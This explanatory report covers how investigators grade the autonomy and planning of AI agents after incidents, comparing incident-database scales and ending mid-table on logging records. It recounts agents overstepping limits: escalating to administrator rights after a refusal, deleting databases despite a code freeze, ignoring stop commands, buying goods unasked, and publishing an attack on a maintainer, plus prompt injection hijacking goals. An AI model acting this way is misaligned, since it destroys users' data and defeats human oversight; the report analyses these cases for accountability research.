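# How autonomy and planning are assessed when AI systems cause harm

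## What separates an AI agent from a language model that uses tools

To assess autonomy after an AI system causes harm, investigators establish which decisions the system made itself and which were made by people or ordinary software. This question comes up more often now that companies let AI systems run commands, send email and change files without asking a person first. PBS News described a public policy debate over such acts in *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). The debate followed disclosures by leading technology companies that their models had hacked into other organisations.

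### Incidents and hazards

Research on AI incidents often borrows its terms from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly high-income countries, which proposed them in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) after more than 18 months of discussion among experts and officials. On the wording in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

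- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. An AI system causes an incident if it wipes a drive that holds someone's only copy of their work, and a hazard if it tries to but the operating system blocks the command.

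Neither definition depends on how autonomous the system was. The phrase "directly or indirectly" covers cases where a person follows a chatbot's bad advice, so classifying an event as an AI incident doesn't establish what the system itself decided.

### Fixed workflows and reasoning loops

A language model takes in text and produces text. Some of that text may be a command, which has no effect until software carries it out. A tool call occurs when software carries out a model's output as an action, such as running code or sending an email. The software that does this, gives the model its input and returns the results is called the scaffold, or the "harness" in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The scaffold can itself cause problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because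 it does not receive all the error messages.

A language model that uses tools is an agent when the model itself, rather than code written in advance, decides which tool call comes next. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

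A little notation makes the difference exact. In a fixed workflow the programmer writes down the steps $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ before the run, and the model only fills in their content. If $x_t$ is the text the model supplies at step $t$, the action is

$$a_t = s_t(x_t)$$

and anyone can read the order of the steps off the code before the system has run. A reasoning loop has no such list. There the action at step $t$ is

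$$a_t = \pi(g, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

where $g$ is the goal, $o_i$ is the result of the $i$-th action, and $\pi$, the policy, is the model's way of getting from that history to a next action. The opening action depends on the goal alone, the tenth on the goal and nine results.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential statement of the loop, writes the policy as a probability, $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t$ holds every earlier observation and action. An investigator who reruns the agent from the same history may therefore see it act differently. *GraphFlow* (2026), a design for workflows that people can verify, replaces the full history with a memory $m_t$, so that $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t)$. When a scaffold condenses the history this way, the action depends on what the memory kept.

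*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes how the loop works in practice. The scaffold sends the model the request and everything recorded so far. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. If it returns calls, the scaffold executes them, adds their outputs to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, though developers commonly add another stopping condition, such as a maximum number of turns.

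An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a reasoning loop with access to tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent similarly, as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed for specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, but many developers do not use the term this way.

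Workflows with branches can be hard to distinguish from agents. A programmer can write "if less than five gigabytes are free, delete the cache", and the next step then depends on a result even though no model chose that step. A model can also influence which branch runs. *FAOPs* (2026), a proposal for describing AI workflows formally, has a level at which the model may produce a value that a condition later tests, but a programmer wrote all the paths and every condition is still an ordinary computable one such as "balance < 0". *FAOPs* labels this level "AI agent", while Anthropic's distinction would make it a workflow, so an investigator can learn very little from what a product is called.

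Writers disagree about whether agents differ from tool-using language models in kind or in degree. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven regulatory and policy texts, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that the difference is structural and that official talk of "levels of autonomy" misdescribes it. On their account, a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving agents. They found that the distinguishing features are more pronounced in agents, but that none is strictly unique to them.

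These positions are compatible. An investigator can check the scaffold to see whether or not the code contains a loop in which the model picks the next action. How much the model could do inside that loop varies with its tools, its permissions and the approvals it needed, and grading scales are meant to measure that variation. But Osmond and Jego understate the model's part. Yao and colleagues found that a model in a loop often failed by repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, unable to work out what to try next. A stronger model in the same loop is more likely to find a way past an obstacle, which can be helpful or harmful.

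### Adaptation, planning and reasoning

Adaptation means changing the next step in response to the result of the last one. Planning means choosing a sequence of steps towards a goal before taking them. A system can do either without the other. A thermostat, for example, adapts to temperature changes but does not plan. In *GraphFlow*, the model can plan with little or no adaptation. It can draft and launch a workflow diagram, and separate software then executes the steps without calling the model to choose each one, unless the diagram contains an explicit AI step.

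A reasoning loop gives a model the chance to adapt at every turn. It does not make the model plan. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, one that takes whichever action scores best right now:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{r}(s, a, T(s,a))$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $\hat{r}$ is the immediate score. They argue that planning also requires looking ahead to where each candidate action leads, using the value of later outcomes to make the present choice, and committing only to the next action before planning again. For example, an agent short of disk space is greedy if it always deletes the largest file it can see, but it is planning if it first works out which files it could restore afterwards.

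Wang and colleagues tested the difference on questions answered by following links through a graph of facts, where a correct path always existed. Greedy policies often began with a "myopic trap", an action that scores well immediately but leads to a bad outcome. Policies with lookahead did so much less often. All the strategies performed equally well after a forced correct first action, and all failed after a forced trap. The researchers also proved that in some environments, every policy that relies on step-by-step scores earns nothing, while a single step of lookahead achieves the best possible result.

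The proof covers the worst case and assumes nothing about the quality of the scores. If a model's score for a next step already reflects where that step leads, the greedy choice and the planned choice are the same. The diagnostic experiments ran by default on LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model that current agents far surpass. The work supports the conceptual point that a series of sensible reactions is no evidence of a plan much better than it supports any claim about what today's agents cannot do.

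"Reasoning" causes a similar confusion because it can refer to two things. One is the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts or answers. The other is the scaffold's repeated calls to the model, which let it base later actions on earlier results even if it writes no thoughts. Yao and colleagues separated the two in practice by testing all four combinations with PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it scored 57.1% with neither, 56.3% with a chain of thought alone, 58.9% with the loop alone and 60.9% with both. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, it scored slightly higher with a chain of thought alone than with both, 29.4% against 27.4%.

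Yao and colleagues define a thought as something that changes only the context, not the outside world. A thought can still contain a plan, as some of theirs did, but the format may discourage long plans. The system prompt in *DeReAct* (2026), a study of ways to make such agents more reliable, requires exactly one thought and one action per response, and the scaffold repeats this cycle. An agent of this kind can therefore take forty coherent steps without ever writing down a plan that covers them all.

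Some planning produces no text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for it inside the Qwen-3 models by giving them openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must in effect have "accountant" ready. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the coming word, performance on the "an" cases fell, which is evidence that the model used those features to choose the article. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes this kind of planning as invisible to behavioural tests. An investigator therefore cannot treat the lack of a written plan as proof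 that the model had none. However, preparing for one word is very different from planning a course of action, and the models in these studies are much smaller than those that run most agents.

### One request, three set-ups

Suppose a person's disk is full and they ask an AI system to free some space.

A chatbot might reply with a command that deletes a folder of temporary files. The user then reads the command, pastes it into a terminal and runs it. *Flowr* (2026), a paper on an agent system for supermarket supply chains, also describes ordinary chatbot use as a process in which the person interprets the response and determines what happens next.

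In a fixed workflow, a script lists the folders on the disk, prompts the model to name one that is safe to remove, deletes that folder and stops. If the deletion fails, the script prints an error and stops.

With an agent, the model receives the goal $g$ and a tool that runs commands. It lists the folders ($o_1$) and tries to delete the largest, but the deletion fails for lack of permission ($o_2$). The model chooses its next action based on the goal and both results, $a_3 = \pi(g, o_1, o_2)$. Because the deletion failed, it looks for another way and finds a command that runs with administrator rights, which it uses to delete the folder and several others. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the first deletion had succeeded, the model might have stopped there.

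| Set-up | Who chose the purpose | Who chose the means | Who carried them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The user | The model proposed a command and the user accepted it | The user |
| Fixed workflow | The user, within the one use the programmer built | The programmer chose to delete a single folder; the model chose which | The script |
| Agent | The user | The model, within the tools and permissions people gave it | The scaffold, on the model's calls |

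The same model could appear in all three rows. The table also slightly overstates the chatbot user's control, since a person who pastes a command they cannot understand has chosen the means only in a limited sense.

Real cases resemble the agent's row. TechRadar reported in *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* that a developer asked Google's coding agent to clear a project's cache and lost an entire drive. Google acknowledged the problem, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported similar losses. Willison (2026) reproduced an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux. In the most common case, according to Sottiaux, the model had full access without protective isolation, tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory to create a temporary one, and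 deleted the real home directory by mistake. On that account, the model itself chose the temporary directory as a means.

### Choosing means without setting the purpose

In the formula for the loop, the goal $g$ is an input. The policy can choose any action the tools allow without changing the goal the user typed, because a goal rarely specifies how to achieve it. For example, an agent told to free disk space could empty a cache or delete ten years of photographs. *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), makes the general point that agents decide autonomously but depend on goals and rules that people defined beforehand.

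While pursuing a user's goal, an agent acquires aims that nobody gave it, such as "get past the refusal". That aim serves the user's goal and would lapse if the disk had space, so it is a means to that goal. The user's stated goal may also leave out part of what the user wanted. "Free some space" omits "and leave my photographs alone", and an agent that deletes them has pursued the stated goal by means the user would have rejected. Neither case shows that the system had a purpose of its own, and finding that it did requires more evidence than a record of inventive means.

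An attacker can use prompt injection to replace the goal a user gave an agent, though the model may still choose every step. The model receives its goal and its tool results as text in a single context, so a result can contain instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user. Ezell and colleagues describe web pages whose malicious text hijacks an agent's goals, causing it to send a user's private information to a stranger.

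### What depends on the answer

The split between purpose, means and execution affects who is responsible and what should change. Both questions involve the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who puts it into service; and the user, who gives it tasks. According to AEPD's guidance, largely the same parties have the most influence on an agent's behaviour, and the user may also decide which tools the agent can access.

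In the disk-space example, a bad command from the chatbot points to the model's advice and the user's decision to run it. A bad deletion in the fixed workflow points to the programmer, who let a script act on a model's answer without a check. With the agent, an investigator has to ask the developer why the model treated a refusal as an obstacle, and ask whoever configured the system why the agent could run a command with administrator rights.

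Harm caused by an agent can also involve companies that had nothing to do with the model. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that Cursor, a coding agent, deleted a company's database in nine seconds. According to Crane, who made the case public, the hosting company Railway allowed the deletion without confirmation and stored the backups close enough to the database that they were deleted with it. Railway later said it had restored the data. The agent chose the command, but a confirmation step at Railway could have stopped it, whatever led the model to issue it.

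## How incident databases grade autonomy

Public incident databases summarize cases like Cursor's nine-second deletion in a few standard fields, which rarely include autonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents, reports that neither of the two large open repositories records how autonomously an agent was running when it failed. That is nearly right, but an outside group has added autonomy grades for a few hundred older incidents in one of the two, the AI Incident Database.

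People or language models assigned the existing grades by reading news reports after the incidents and picking a level from a scale. The scales measure different things, and the top level means the most autonomy on some and the least on others.

### The CSET question

The outside group was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Its annotators answered the question "How autonomously did the technology operate at the time of the incident?", in the wording of the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, by choosing one of three levels:

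- Autonomy1, "fully autonomous": the system operates independently, and no human oversees it, interacts with it or intervenes while it runs.
- Autonomy2, "human-on-loop": the system decides or acts, but a human watches and can override it in real time.
- Autonomy3, "human-in-the-loop": the system supplies information or suggestions, and a human actively chooses to go ahead with them.

Level 1 is the most autonomous, the reverse of most other scales. The kind of input doesn't affect the level, so a system that starts from a person's typed request can still be at level 1.

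Of the three set-ups for freeing disk space, the chatbot whose command the user pastes into a terminal is at level 3. The agent that runs unwatched is at level 1, and so is the fixed workflow, since nobody watches the script while it deletes the folder. The CSET question therefore gives the same grade to a script with fixed steps and an agent that chose all of its own steps.

Level 2 has two different definitions. The charts page requires that a human "actively observes" the system, while the definitions given to annotators, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, require only that a human "can observe and override" it. The difference could change the grade of a fatal Tesla crash that Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount. The car's Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. He could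 have watched and taken over, so the case is level 2 under the annotators' definition, but it may well be level 1 under the one on the charts page.

Two annotators classified each incident independently, and reviewers then checked their work. The results are still weak evidence of how common each level is. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) explains that CSET did not choose its incidents at random and that the database itself is skewed towards incidents that journalists find newsworthy.

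People also seem to find autonomy hard to grade. *Classifying AI Systems*, by Aiken and Dunn, describes a survey in which respondents sorted example systems using several frameworks that CSET had developed with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. Respondents classified a system's impact consistently and accurately, but under every framework they struggled to classify its autonomy consistently. They were grading descriptions of systems, not incidents, so the result is more a reason for caution about the concept than evidence of how well CSET's annotators apply it.

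### MIT's machine-graded item

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker (2025) uses a language model to classify incidents in the same database. A June 2025 update added a national-security assessment. It rates each incident's impact in five areas, including critical infrastructure and information warfare, and classifies the threat by imminence, novelty and autonomy, which the initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework* calls "threat characteristics". The autonomy classification is meant to help describe a danger to a country, not to establish who decided what.

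The labels run from "human-controlled" to "fully autonomous". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact*, the large majority of incidents involve human-controlled systems, and the number attributed to fully autonomous systems has fallen every year since 2022. This is surprising because many companies were deploying agents during that time. It is also hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Mellon corpus, which covers 2016 to 2026 and has most of its high-autonomy incidents in the later years. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, because the other trends MIT reports alongside this one end in 2024. A wave of deepfakes and scams made by people using AI as a tool could also have lowered the share of incidents labelled fully autonomous, but it would not explain a fall in their number.

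A separate MIT field, Entity, is easy to confuse with autonomy. It records who or what is presented as the main cause of the risk. The AI Incident Database lists 699 incidents under AI, 281 under humans and 8 under "other". Most incidents are also classed as under human control, so if the two fields cover roughly the same incidents, some must be classed as both caused mainly by AI and under human control.

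It is unclear how far the model's grades can be trusted. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool, which uses a model to summarise and classify each incident and briefly justify every choice. Spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. In a later pilot, reported in the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026), two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents in five ways. After some rewriting of its instructions, the best model matched the level of agreement between the two experts on all five. But the experts had agreed only weakly on severity, and autonomy was not one of the five classifications. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, but nobody has completed a systematic validation study, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming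 us?* The trend in autonomous incidents is worth investigating but should not be used as evidence in a finding about a particular case.

### Scales based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. The last column applies these levels to the disk-space request.

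| Level | User's role | What the user does | Freeing disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps when asked | The user picks folders and asks the agent what each contains |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's list, then each deletes some items |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; can pause the agent but not take over | The agent asks which projects are still active, then deletes |
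| L4 | Approver | Steps in only for blockers, such as a missing password or a consequential action | The agent asks once, before using administrator rights |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch | The agent deletes what it sees fit |

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. The same model with the same tools could therefore sit in any row. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has more agency and less autonomy.

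The proposed test fits this definition poorly. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then lets the user help a little more in each round until the agent's score passes a threshold. An agent that passes alone is at L5. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its capability. For example, an agent might be able to do everything alone, but its designers make it ask before each deletion. Under the definition it is at L4 or lower, but the test would place it at L5 if the tester switched off the permission step.

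Security researchers use shorter scales. CERT/CC's *Autonomy*, from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, has three values: "gated" for an agent that cannot act without human approval, "scoped" for one that acts alone within tight bounds, and "free-running" for one that acts in live systems with no human in the loop. The middle value is useful because it accounts for how much the agent could access. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, run by a company that sells AI security, lets readers filter incidents by autonomy. It also has separate codes for who acted, what the agent could access and whether a safeguard held, all of which an investigator would want to keep distinct from autonomy and from each other.

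### Intended and effective autonomy

The autonomy a system has during an incident can differ from what its design specifies. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish intended autonomy, the freedom to act without human approval that a system's design gives it, from effective autonomy, the freedom it actually had during the events that led to the harm. Intended autonomy can differ between tools or types of action within one product. For example, an agent may be free to read any file but need approval to delete one.

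In one incident in the Carnegie Mellon corpus, an agent built on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, began deleting the Gmail inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. It ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. The incident nominally fits CSET's level 2, in which a human watches the system and can override it, but in practice she could only watch until she ended the process.

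Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, so they grade intended autonomy. CSET asks about autonomy at "the time of the incident", so it grades effective autonomy. The Carnegie Mellon coders did too, since they went by what people were actually doing. An agent graded L4 can therefore be involved in an incident graded level 1 without either grade being wrong.

The same model can also receive different grades, because a grade belongs to a deployment. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent needs a click before every command. It only suggests, and the user chooses, so an incident is at CSET level 3. If the user lets it run but watches with a stop button, the level is 2. If the user leaves it on overnight, the level is 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give a real case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen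 for about $31. A version that could only report would have answered the same request with a list.

A single autonomy grade may not fit a whole run. A user who approves ten commands one by one and then clicks "allow all" has changed the agent's effective autonomy partway through. The grade that matters is the one at the harmful step. Pustozerova and colleagues list how to document autonomy among the open problems for future research.

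### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

The Carnegie Mellon study is the most careful attempt so far to grade autonomy across many incidents. On 17 June 2026 the researchers took a snapshot of both open repositories, with 2,249 records from AIAAIC, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They searched these 3,754 records for the names of 98 agent products, for the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. The three searches returned 979 records, or 950 after the researchers removed duplicates.

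They then checked each candidate against its news reports and excluded 255, leaving 695. Of the 255, 135 were excluded because the subject was not an agent by their definition, 52 because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the harm had not arisen between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

The search missed an estimated quarter of the incidents that qualify. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 228 of the passed-over records would qualify. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which is some reassurance about the categories but doesn't make the counts more reliable.

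The study also defines "agent" broadly, as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals a user has specified. Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and companion chatbots all qualify, though in most of these incidents no model was choosing its next tool call in a loop. The researchers included such systems as a baseline.

The coders rated each incident as low or high autonomy, based on the role that people actually held at the moment of failure. Low autonomy means that the user steers or shares the work and is present for everything the system contributes. High autonomy means that the agent takes the lead, "making and acting on decisions itself", while the user only delegates, approves or observes. The coders rated 453 incidents (65.2%) as low and 242 (34.8%) as high.

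In a separate analysis, two researchers classified what had gone wrong between people and the system. They described 200 randomly chosen incidents in their own words, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 failure modes. An incident can have several of these.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
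| Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
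| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occur in both bands, and the study's main claim is that higher autonomy more often changes the form a failure takes than creates a new kind. A boundary violation might be an image tool lightening a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot (low autonomy) or Operator buying the eggs (high autonomy). The study concludes that lowering an agent's autonomy is not a sufficient safeguard.

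They acknowledge that the finding partly results from how they developed the modes. They drew mostly on low-autonomy incidents, and might have arrived at different modes from a corpus made up mostly of incidents involving agents. Broad categories also tend to include cases at every level of autonomy. For example, at least one chatbot has very likely done more than it was asked to do.

The most lopsided rows should also be read with care. "No timely intervention" means that nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect, and 54 of its 60 incidents are in the high band. The two labels partly describe the same fact, because coders put an incident in the high band when people had stepped back from the individual actions, which left those people badly placed to intervene. The researchers draw no conclusions about how common each mode is in real use. They also point out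 that the high band is the newer band, so some differences between the columns may be differences between older and newer products.

### What a kappa of 0.95 establishes

To check whether the grades depended on who assigned them, the two coders independently graded the same 139 incidents, a fifth of the corpus. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 for their agreement on autonomy.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two coders who sort incidents into two bands at random will often agree by luck, especially if one band is much bigger than the other. If $p_o$ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

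$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that both coders used the two bands in the proportions found in the whole corpus. By luck alone, both would choose "low" for $0.652^2 \approx 0.425$ of incidents and both would choose "high" for $0.348^2 \approx 0.121$, so

$$p_e \approx 0.425 + 0.121 \approx 0.55$$

Solving the first equation for the observed agreement gives

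$$p_o = p_e + \kappa(1 - p_e) \approx 0.546 + 0.95 \times 0.454 \approx 0.98$$

On that assumption the coders agreed on about 136 of the 139 incidents and disagreed on three.

This consistency is excellent, and better than the coders managed for any of the 12 failure modes, where kappa ran from 0.74 to 0.93. It also looks much better than that of Aiken and Dunn's respondents, who had trouble with autonomy. That comparison makes the study look a little better than it should, because these coders chose between two bands, had helped write the definitions, and had discussed them for sixteen rounds. Strangers with only the written definitions might agree less often. Only one coder graded each of the other 556 incidents.

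Coders can grade consistently even if the grade doesn't measure planning. Kappa measures only how well the two coders' answers agree, so it can't show whether either answer matches what happened inside the agent. Both coders read the same news reports and judged what the people were doing when things went wrong, which reporters usually include. Reporters can seldom tell whether the agent had worked out a sequence of steps before taking the first one. If both coders treat an absent user as a sign that the agent planned, they will agree perfectly, even in cases where it didn't.

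### Replit, Kiro and the OpenClaw post

Three incidents from the corpus show how the scales apply to real cases. All three happened after CSET stopped annotating, so this report assigns the CSET levels and user roles by applying the definitions to the facts as Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe them.

In July 2025 a company founder was using a coding agent made by Replit, a platform for building software. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes and had put it under an explicit freeze. The agent still ran destructive commands on a live system and deleted the company's production database, which he discovered afterwards.

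In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, so it could change live systems without the usual approval from two people. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

In 2026 a coding agent built on OpenClaw submitted a change to a software project. The project rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about the volunteer who maintained the project and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

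| Incident | CSET level | Carnegie Mellon band | User's role in effect | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 1 | High | Observer, after the fact | Little: destructive commands despite a freeze |
| Kiro | 1 | High | Observer, though the rules called for approvers | Some: deletion as a step towards rebuilding |
| OpenClaw post | 1 | High | Observer, as far as the account shows | More: a search, then a post, both after a setback |

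The incidents have identical grades, although the evidence for them differs. In the Replit case, the known facts fit three explanations equally well: the agent planned to clear the database and decided the freeze did not matter, it lost track of the freeze, or it ran a command without understanding what it would destroy. The agent later described its act as a deletion "without permission", but an admission written afterwards is weak evidence of what produced the command.

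Kiro's case looks more like planning, since deleting an environment makes sense only if something will replace it. But it is unclear from the account whether the agent compared this with less drastic repairs or considered the effect on customers. The word "bypassed" can also mislead, because if the engineer's access already allowed changes without a second signature, the agent had no obstacle to plan around. Intended autonomy was low for this kind of change, but effective autonomy was high because of the access people had set up.

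The OpenClaw post is the best evidence of adaptation among the three, because the rejection changed what the agent did next. The agent's search before the post suggests some planning, though it may have thought of publishing only after it found something. The owner's instructions to the agent are also unknown. If they included a standing instruction to hit back at critics, a person would have made part of the decision, but the CSET level and the band would stay the same.

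These accounts are second-hand. The study cites one AIAAIC entry each for Kiro and the OpenClaw post. For Replit, it adds two news articles whose headlines mention an apology from the company's chief executive. The apology confirms that something went wrong but doesn't explain how the agent chose its commands. Only someone with the logs could explain that, and public records rarely include them.

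### Human absence graded as machine planning

Graders can see whether a person was there but usually cannot see how the machine decided, so they treat a person's absence as evidence that the machine both operated independently and made its own decisions. A reader who sees "high autonomy" or "fully autonomous" beside an incident is therefore likely to picture more than the graders saw, namely a machine that formed a plan and carried it out. The definitions encourage this to some extent, since the Carnegie Mellon high band describes an agent "making and acting on decisions itself", and CSET's levels 1 and 2 describe a system that operates independently.

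Systems with no apparent planning can get the top autonomy grade. The corpus's high-autonomy examples include the Tesla crash and an Australian telephone company's incident-management bot, which kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Neither account contains any sign of planning. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which runs unsupervised in the background, would also get a high grade.

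An agent can also plan extensively with little autonomy. For example, it can draft a twenty-step plan, weigh the alternatives and then wait for its user to approve each step. CSET grades an incident that follows as level 3, the least autonomous. If the user approved the steps without reading them, the grade doesn't show that the harmful idea came from the agent.

The same product can get different ratings on different scales. GitHub Copilot suggests code and a programmer decides whether to accept it, which makes it level 3 on CSET's scale. Feng and colleagues use "copilot" to illustrate L1, their lowest level. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include a complaint that Copilot reproduced other people's code without attribution among their high-autonomy examples, presumably because their high band includes cases where users merely approve what a system proposes. Merging data from these sources would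 combine opposite ratings of the same kind of system.

The coders explain that they kept to two bands based on people's roles because incident reports rarely document other differences between deployments consistently enough for reliable finer grades. These differences include which actions need approval, whether the agent works in the background and how much it can access. The coders could, however, observe whether the user was present or absent across the whole corpus. They also based the failure modes on evidence in the reports and avoided inferring intentions or mental states. They acknowledge that the high band groups a user who approved a plan before the agent started with one who saw only a summary at the end, although the first had a chance to prevent the harm.

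Leaving planning out of the scale was the right choice for a study of how people and agents fail together. Coders would have had to guess at planning from newspaper stories, and kappa would probably have been much lower. Using the grade for other purposes causes problems, such as when someone cites it in a liability dispute to argue that the agent decided for itself.

The grade can help an investigator narrow down the source of a harmful step. If no person approved or watched the step, then no person chose it at that moment, which leaves the model, the code around it, or an earlier decision by whoever set the system up. To tell these apart, the investigator has to examine that code and the run itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that databases should also record how many actions occurred between the last human input and the harm. That would help, because an agent that took forty steps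 alone had far more opportunity to carry out a plan than one that took a single step. But a high count wouldn't establish that the agent had a plan, since each step could be a separate reaction.

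## The records needed to reconstruct an agent's decisions

The companies involved hold most of the records that could show what caused a harmful step. Ezell and colleagues worked out which of these records an investigator needs. They started from aviation accident investigation, where analysts trace a crash from the unsafe act back through the conditions at the time and the supervision of the crew to the organisation's practices.

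### From causes to errors

The framework begins with system factors, which stay the same every time someone uses the agent. They include the data and feedback used in training, the training method, the scaffold, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. A fault in any of these can cause many similar incidents. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. Faults in training are harder to trace. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

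Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had in a particular run. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up a shopper's past orders before giving advice. If the order system limits the number of requests, the lookup sometimes fails and the shopper gets generic advice, though the same agent may give the next shopper a good answer.

System and contextual factors lead to what the framework calls cognitive errors, which are flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. An agent goes through these four functions in order, and repeats them as it moves from one task to the next. The example is a coding agent that has to add payments through Stripe, an online payment service, to a web application:

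- Observing: the agent overlooks an existing part of the code that handles certain requests, and plans to write a duplicate.
- Understanding: it misses what a subscription involves, so it writes no code to bill customers again when the next payment falls due.
- Deciding: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe supplies ready-made ones that carry less security risk.
- Acting: it leaves out error handling as it writes the code.

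The disk-cleaning agent that switched to administrator rights after being refused fits the same chain. Training that rewarded finished tasks would be a system factor, access to administrator rights would be a contextual factor, and treating the refusal as an obstacle would be a decision error.

Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe visible flaws in output and behaviour and do not imply a human-like mental state. They also count undesirable goals as errors. If an agent's task is to find a product that suits a shopper and it instead manipulates the shopper into buying something, it has made a cognitive error, even if the manipulation was skilful. A finding of "error in deciding" could therefore mean either that the agent blundered or that it pursued something its user did not want.

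### Which record tests which explanation

Investigators need different records to test each possible cause. Most of these records come from the activity log, which holds the inputs and outputs of the model and of every component of the scaffold.

| Record | What an investigator can test with it |
|---|---|
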